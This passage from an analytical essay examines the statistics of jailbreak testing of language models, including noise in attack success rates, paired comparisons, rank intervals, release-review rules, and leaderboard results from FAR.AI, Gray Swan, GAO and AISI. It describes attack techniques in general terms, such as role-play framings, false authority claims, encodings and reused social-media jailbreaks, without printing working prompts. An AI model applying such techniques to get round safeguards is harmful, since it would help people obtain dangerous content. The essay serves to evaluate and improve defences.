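Estimates of run-to-run variation are also unreliable when the test is small. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, repeated four attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. In most configurations, the ASR varied by up to 20 points between seeds, and in one by 50. But they used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the ASR by ten points. If ten unrelated prompts each had a 50% chance of success, the standard deviation between runs would be about 16 points by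 chance alone. Their advice to average over at least three seeds is sensible, but their results can't be used to estimate how much a test with hundreds of requests would vary.

The judge can add randomness too. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, its verdict on a saved response never changed. This is an easy way to remove one source of noise, but the repeated verdict can still be wrong.

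Lowering the target model's temperature for the same reason is a bad idea because it changes the model being tested. Miller also shows that a lower temperature can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1-8B still gave inconsistent results on 5.1% of requests at a temperature of zero, compared with 23.6% at one.

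Larsen also found that the unstable verdicts were concentrated in a few subjects. Verdicts were unstable for about 89% of requests for copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A tester with a limited budget could therefore run every request a few times and then add runs where the verdicts disagree, as long as each request keeps the same weight in the final score.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

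Looking at each model's interval separately is a poor way to compare two models. When both models receive the same requests, a paired test is better because it removes the variation caused by some requests being hard or easy for both.

Suppose attacks break 40 of 200 requests on model A and 56 of the same 200 on model B, a difference of eight points. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the half-width for the difference would be 8.3 points, so the models could be equally vulnerable. The results for each request give more information:

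| | B broken | B not broken |
|---|---|---|
| A broken | 34 | 6 |
| A not broken | 22 | 138 |

The 172 requests on which the models agree don't affect the difference. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the other 28 would be equally likely to have succeeded against either model, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The half-width for the paired difference is 5.1 points, so the eight-point gap is now clearly above zero.

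Wang compared many pairs of models on ordinary benchmarks and found that the error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the error of one model's score. Without pairing, it is about 1.4 times as large. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest difference an unpaired test with one answer per problem could detect was about 11 points. Pairing the problems and averaging over many answers reduced that to between two and four points. Jailbreak tests may not follow the same pattern, but a tester who has saved the result for every request can check.

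Pairing also works with multi-turn attacks if the tester first reduces each request to one result per model. But an adaptive attacker holds a different conversation with each model, so the models' results will probably be less correlated and pairing will help less.

### Many comparisons and ranks as intervals

Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If all the models were equally vulnerable and the tester checked every pair at the usual 5% level, about five pairs would appear to differ.

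Cisco's eight lowest scores show how this can mislead. The largest gap among them is 8.3 points, between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.6. With a design effect of 2.9, two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about 2% of the time, so the gap would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. But eight models form 28 pairs, and the largest of 28 gaps is likely to be large by chance alone. Dividing 5% by 28 gives a stricter limit of 0.18%, which this gap doesn't meet.

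Holm's correction is a slightly less strict version of the same idea. The tester sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with a threshold of 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on. The tester stops at the first probability that is above its threshold. This keeps the chance of making even one false claim at or below 5%.

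Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, use these corrected tests to report each model's rank as an interval. With *M* models and rank 1 as the safest, the limits are

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number of models clearly safer}$$

$$\text{worst rank} = M - \text{number of models clearly more vulnerable}$$

The table applies this method to Cisco's published multi-turn rates, with Holm's correction and the assumed design effect of 2.9. The tests are unpaired because the study gives only totals.

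| Model | Multi-turn ASR | Rank by score | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 2 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | 7 | 1 to 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 10 | 4 to 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | 14 | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88.30% | 15 | 15 |

Nova 2 Lite has the lowest score, but the test can't establish that it is the safest. Each interval has 95% confidence on its own, and intervals with 95% confidence for all the models at once would be wider. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically resolved" if the interval for their difference excludes zero, and unresolved otherwise.

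The width of a rank interval also depends on what the tester counts as one case. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed the results of 15 models on 57 school and professional subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. When they counted all 570,000 combinations as separate cases, every model had a single exact rank. When they counted each subject as one case, several intervals overlapped. The narrow intervals apply only to the questions and wordings tested, while the wider ones also allow for new subjects. Similarly, thousands of responses about five kinds of harm may be enough to rank models precisely on those five but provide little evidence about a sixth.

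A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and records how the ranks change. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, also by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on paired tests. The bootstrap is therefore a risky choice for ranking jailbreak results, where near-ties are likely, as Cisco's lower scores show.

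The same paper describes intervals that predict a model's rank on a new task. They could also be used to predict its rank under a new attack scenario. But the method needs many scenarios, and with only five, as in Cisco's case, it can't give a useful interval with more than about 67% confidence. It also assumes that new scenarios resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when attackers are trying to invent different ones.

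A very large test can also detect differences too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing an indifference margin in advance and testing whether the gap exceeds it. For example, a buyer might decide to ignore any difference below three points. Software can handle most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that takes a table of per-item results and produces intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons of many models.

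### Testing Cisco's decision rules

Conley and Chang propose holding a new release for review if its ASR rises by more than three points on any of three attack procedures or three content types. They set the threshold at three points so that it would exceed the largest half-width in their single-turn results, which was 2.11 points for Nova Lite.

That half-width is wrong for this rule because it describes one score, and a change between releases involves two. If both scores have a half-width of 2.11 points and the results are unrelated, the half-width for the change is √(2.11² + 2.11²), or 2.98 points, which leaves almost no margin.

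The 2.11-point figure is also based on all 2,006 single-turn prompts, while the rule applies to small parts of that set. Suppose a procedure has 100 prompts and a true ASR of 37.5%, the average for Cisco's most successful procedure. The half-width for a change between two releases would be about 13 points. If the new release were exactly as safe as the old one, its score would still rise by more than three points about 30% of the time. With three such procedures, the rule would hold back roughly two-thirds of releases that were as safe as their predecessors, even before it checked the content types.

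Using the same prompts for both releases would help, but perhaps not enough. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, each check would still give a false alarm nearly a quarter of the time. Without pairing, a procedure would need about 2,000 prompts to reduce the half-width to three points, about as many as in Cisco's whole single-turn set.

The rule can also miss real problems. If the true rise is exactly three points, the measured rise will be below the threshold about half the time, however large the test. And a model that starts at 2% could more than double its ASR without triggering a review.

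A better rule would use a paired interval for the change. The developer could hold the release if the whole interval is above zero and collect more data if the interval is too wide to support a decision. For severe harms, a safer rule would approve a release only if the interval rules out a rise of more than a chosen amount. The developer would then delay the release, rather than approve it, if the test was too small to rule out such a rise.

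Conley and Chang's other rule is to review a model manually when its single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. This rule is more reliable because it uses scores for whole models, and the half-width for such a gap is only about five to eight points with the assumed design effect. All eight models they flagged have gaps clearly different from zero.

Chance can still affect whether a model is flagged when its gap is near 15 points. GPT-5.2's measured gap is 18.8 points with a half-width of 6.6, so its true gap could be below 15. Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't flagged, but its measured gap is between 12.6 and 14.0 points, so its true gap could be above 15. A mistake here matters less than an error in the three-point rule, because it only leads to an unnecessary or missed review. A cautious developer could review every model whose interval reaches 15 points.

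## What the spread says about how uniform defences are

A narrow spread in attack success rates is evidence of uniform defences only if the test could have distinguished good defences from bad ones. Suppose four models have rates between 1% and 4%, and another four have rates between 95% and 98%, so both groups have a range of three points. The first group may share strong defences and the second group weak ones. But very weak attacks could also have produced the low rates, and very large attack budgets could have produced the high ones.

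A wide spread has more possible causes. One developer may have put more work into safeguards than another. The attacks may have been developed on only some of the models. The tester may have compared bare models with filtered products, as Artificial Analysis deliberately does in its index. Or developers may disagree about what a model should refuse. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that on SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology prompts, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts while 35% refused fewer than 20%. Some of the models with low refusal rates probably have poor safeguards. Others may come from developers who consider many of the prompts acceptable, and the refusal rates can't distinguish between the two.

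The spread also depends on which models are tested. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports attack success rates for ten commercial models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, ranging from 2% on Claude Opus 4 to 96% on Mistral Small. Claude Opus 4 was a flagship and Mistral Small a small, cheap model, so the 94-point range reflects differences between kinds of product as well as between companies.

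### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard avoids several of these problems because it compares four companies' flagship models under the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, including role-play framings, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly adapted from public sources. A program randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

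They tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains. If an attack succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. This definition is meant to capture a reusable method rather than one lucky answer.

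| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Each of the first two costs is an average, the money spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. The $14,000 is a floor, calculated for searches that found none. Timm and colleagues work out how rare a working attack would have to be for a search to find nothing, then calculate the cost of searching for something that rare. After 1,000 failures, for example, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three attacks in 1,000 would work. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 share this floor, but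 they may not be equally strong, because the test was too easy for both.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the spread as more than a hundredfold, but that ratio depends on how the attacker works. If the attacker tests every candidate in full instead of screening it on a few requests first, the median cost across the five domains is $925 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini, while the floor for the other two models stays at about $14,200. The gap could then be as small as fifteenfold for Grok and fourfold for Gemini. The ranking is much more robust than the ratio, since the order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

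The difference between Grok and Gemini also depends on the attacker's skill, and it matters little against a competent one. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search but only 1.7 times as many among the expert's attacks, 77% of which worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini.

### What could explain the gap

Different policies probably don't explain FAR.AI's result. Timm and colleagues asked each model to label all 360 requests as harmful or harmless. The models labelled every request as harmful or refused to process it, except for one that Grok labelled harmless. The researchers also sent each model every request ten times with no attack. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none. Testing without attacks would therefore have shown a gap of only about four percentage points between the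 four models.

The choice of attacks may explain part of the gap. FAR.AI adapted published techniques instead of copying them, and its expert didn't design attacks for any particular model. But according to the launch article, the accompanying standard, which sets out the attacks a model should withstand, is built entirely from defences that other developers already use. Testing with attacks that some developers can already stop favours those developers. This is fair for a minimum standard, which is what FAR.AI set out to write, but the gap might be smaller under attacks that are new to everyone.

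Claude Fable 5's recent history is a reason not to read too much into a result of zero. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its result describes the repaired version. Other attacks had evidently worked on the earlier version.

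The remaining explanation, and the one FAR.AI gives, is unequal investment. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered defences in May and July 2025 and have worked on them since. This fits the results well, but four models are a small sample, and FAR.AI has no figures for what each company spent.

The leaderboard also uses only fixed scripts, so it leaves out adaptive attacks, which matter most for multi-turn testing. Timm and colleagues left these for a later version because of their cost, but noted that they can be especially effective against well-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. How the four models compare in adaptive conversations is unknown, and the top two could be closer to the others than the costs suggest.

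### Two narrower results

US government tests from the same year showed no spread between services. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) summarises covert tests run in spring 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO obtained feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from all four services, in under 12 hours each.

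This result and FAR.AI's are compatible. GAO looked for one workable plan from each service, while FAR.AI looked for a method that works on three-quarters of a domain's requests. GAO also tested earlier in the year, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its pass-or-fail results, after up to 12 hours of testing, don't distinguish a service that broke in ten minutes from one that took many hours to break. GAO also gave each service only one of the two scenarios, so its test could show that all four were breakable but wasn't suited to ranking them.

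Gray Swan's two misuse-safeguard benchmarks do use multi-turn attacks, although they combine them with single-turn attacks in one figure. They cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. These were the newest results in early December 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
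| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models look fairly uniform when compared in points, differing by at most 4.3 on chemical weapons and 3.3 on biological ones, but the chemical attacks succeeded about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra. For harm this severe, the ratio may matter more than the difference in points. Three recent flagships from two rich companies are a poor guide to the other 51 models. Google's model also did worse than OpenAI's in FAR.AI's test, which used older models and different attacks, and this is modest evidence that the difference between the two companies is real and has lasted.

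### Uneven defences inside one model

A model's defences can be much stronger against one kind of harm than another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about jailbreak testing at the UK's AISI, Davies (2025) describes one model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours. In these examples, jailbreak times varied more between domains within one model (thirtyfold) than between providers (tenfold).

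Davies calls time a rough measure, and one example shows why. Of two models released six months apart, one took ten minutes to break and the other more than seven hours, but the team broke the first with a public attack it already knew. The ten minutes therefore reflect the team's prior knowledge as well as the model's weakness. The talk dates from December 2025, so the specific times are probably out of date, but defences are still uneven across models.

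FAR.AI's results from July 2026 show the same pattern. The next table gives Timm and colleagues' estimate of what a universal jailbreak would cost in each domain. The percentages are the share of plain requests that the company's service blocked before the model wrote anything, averaged over the two halves of the request set.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
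| Chemical | $102 (39%) | $307 (1%) | None found (1%) | None found (100%) |
| Biological | None found (82%) | None found (99%) | None found (90%) | None found (100%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 (6%) | $393 (0%) | None found (11%) | None found (100%) |
| Explosives | $164 (0%) | $316 (0%) | None found (8%) | None found (100%) |
| Cyberattacks | $206 (0%) | $581 (0%) | None found (88%) | None found (100%) |

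All four companies filter biology heavily, and it is the only domain with no universal jailbreak on any model. The launch article is therefore wrong to suggest that an attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58. That figure is an average that includes attacks that were universal in only one domain, and most of the random attacks worked in only one.

These filters can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few plain requests about chemical weapons or explosives, yet none of the attacks was universal in those domains either. The model's refusal training, or a later layer that checks its reasoning or answer, may have stopped them. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to attack in the table. An attack can disguise a request that a filter would otherwise recognise, so the share of plain requests blocked only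 roughly indicates how much protection a filter gives.

The judge may also have made biology look safer than it is. People who checked its verdicts found that it had missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyberattacks. If it missed a third of the successes under every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The problem is probably smaller than that, since the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cyberattacks.

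Grok 4.5 had none of those ten weaknesses. In the other four domains, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A general improvement in the model would probably help in every domain, so this looks like targeted work on biology. Davies gives the same explanation for the differences AISI found between domains.

The ranking of domains is less certain than the ranking of models. Of the domains where Grok was broken, cyberattacks cost the most to jailbreak in the table, at $206, but they were the cheapest in the launch article, at $24. The $24 is a simple average of the money spent per jailbreak found. The $206 includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, and attacks built from the same techniques count as partial duplicates in its calculation. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been variations on a few ideas.

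DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was uniformly weak against the jailbreaks tested on it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported that it refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop.

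DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores differ by only two points between domains, one of the smallest spreads of any model here, because the attacks got past its defences in every domain. Neither this spread nor the uniform score of zero for direct requests shows how uniform its defences are.

### Capability explains little of the difference

Davies tested whether models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent, in which case the spread would shrink as weaker models caught up. The test used data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, and compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, with an R² of 0.097.

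R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here, GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The other 90% comes from other factors, including measurement noise.

Davies concludes that effort and investment have driven the improvements, through separate classifiers and extra training. The R² weakens one rival explanation but doesn't prove this conclusion, because companies also differ in their policies and in when they release models, and GPQA is, as Davies acknowledges, a flawed measure of capability. The thirtyfold difference between domains within a single model is stronger evidence. A classifier built for biology could explain that gap, but general capability can't, because the same model is answering in every domain.

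If this is right, the spread between developers won't close on its own. A company could release a much more capable model next year with the same weak safeguards, and a successful jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker.

### The average model or the weakest one

FAR.AI argues that the weakest frontier models largely determine how safe everyone is, because attackers can switch to whichever model complies. How far this holds depends on how many models an attacker tries.

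If one of ten equally capable models can always be jailbroken and the rest never can, an attacker who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success, which equals the average attack success rate. An attacker who tries three has a 30% chance, and one who tries all ten is certain to succeed, because success then depends only on the weakest model. A public leaderboard would let attackers go straight to that model instead of trying all ten. This is a real drawback of publishing one, though perhaps an acceptable one if it pushes the developers of the weakest models to improve.

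Fixing the problem one company at a time offers limited protection, because attackers can switch models. If Grok 4.5 became as hard to break as Claude Fable 5, the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested would be Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the attacker's cost would rise from $58 to $278. If Google fixed Gemini too, the attacker could use a jailbreak copied from social media on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so attackers will have that option for as long as the model is useful.

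The best reply is that models differ in what a successful attack yields. An attacker gains nothing from breaking a model that doesn't know the answer. One way to write this is

$$\text{expected gain from model } m = p_m \times v_m$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the chance that the attack works and *v<sub>m</sub>* is the value of the answer to the attacker. If a small old model breaks 90% of the time and its answer is worth 1, the expected gain is 0.9. If a frontier model breaks 5% of the time and its answer is worth 30, the expected gain is 1.5, and the better-defended model is the greater danger.

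There is some evidence that *v* varies this much. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a 2025 FAR.AI project, removed the safeguards from Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the more powerful models had more potentially dangerous knowledge and complied with dangerous requests. A ranking that puts a tiny model at the bottom may therefore be a poor measure of the risk of mass harm.

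The reply is much weaker against FAR.AI's own comparison, because all four of its models are flagships. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so Grok's answers could have been worse than Claude's would have been. But the difference in quality would have to be very large to make up for 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and none for Claude. Defenders also can't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Earlier research found that they did, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. Struppek and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

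The model to worry about is the least defended one that is capable enough to help with the harm in question. Almost any model can write a phishing email, including old ones that people can run at home, so better safeguards on frontier models will make little difference to a determined criminal. Perhaps only a handful of models are capable enough to help with a biological weapon, and the least defended of these sets the level of protection. Testers should therefore report each model's capability in the relevant subject next to its attack success rate, so that readers can ignore models that aren't capable enough to help.

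The average is still useful for harms that arise when people aren't looking for the weakest model. Someone who gets abusive text or bad medical advice from the assistant on their phone usually didn't choose it for its weak safeguards. For these harms, an average weighted by each model's number of users is the better summary, and a weak model with few users barely affects it.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

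A tester can look for the cause of a spread by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the spread shrinks. Most published comparisons report the spread but give only an untested explanation for it.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on some models only | Run the same model with and without its filters | Bare models score alike, and the gap appears only with filters on |
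| Different policies | Use only requests that every developer prohibits | The gap shrinks on clear-cut requests and remains on borderline ones |
| Attacks tuned to some models | Add attacks that nobody has used before | The ranking changes under the new attacks |
| A test that is too easy or too hard | Add stronger and weaker attacks | Models with similar scores move apart |

The first test is simple for open-weight models, because the tester can put a filter in front of them, but for closed models it needs the developer's help. AI Safety Newsletter describes one suitable pair, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos, which is the same model without the safeguards and which Anthropic offers to trusted organisations. If the same attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Mythos and never on Fable 5, the safeguards around the model would be what blocked them. If the attacks failed on both, the model's training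 would explain the result. Testers without that access can at least record, as Timm and colleagues did, whether each refusal came from the model itself or from the service before the model wrote anything.

For the second test, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a useful set of 542 biology prompts that experts sorted into three tiers. The top tier covers the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should restrict. The middle tier covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to everyone. If two developers' models differ only on the middle tier, the developers probably have different policies. If one of the models answers top-tier prompts under attack, its safeguards are weak by almost anyone's standard.

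SecureBio's results also show that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, while most other models' scores stayed flat. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats such changes as evidence that companies adjust their safeguards after release. Testing one company's model in October and another's in November could create a gap that is due only to the dates, so all the models in a comparison should be tested within the same few days. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models, which is probably too short a time to explain a difference as large as the one it found.

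New attacks are the most expensive of these tests and probably the most informative. The tester has to commission them from people who haven't seen how the models perform, use them only once, and compare each model's score on them with its score on well-known attacks. If known attacks succeed 2% of the time against two models, but new ones succeed 5% of the time against the first and 50% against the second, the second model's developer has mostly learned to block known attacks. Half of the new attacks should be adaptive conversations with the same budget for every model, because nobody has yet published that comparison for the models at the top of FAR.AI's leaderboard.
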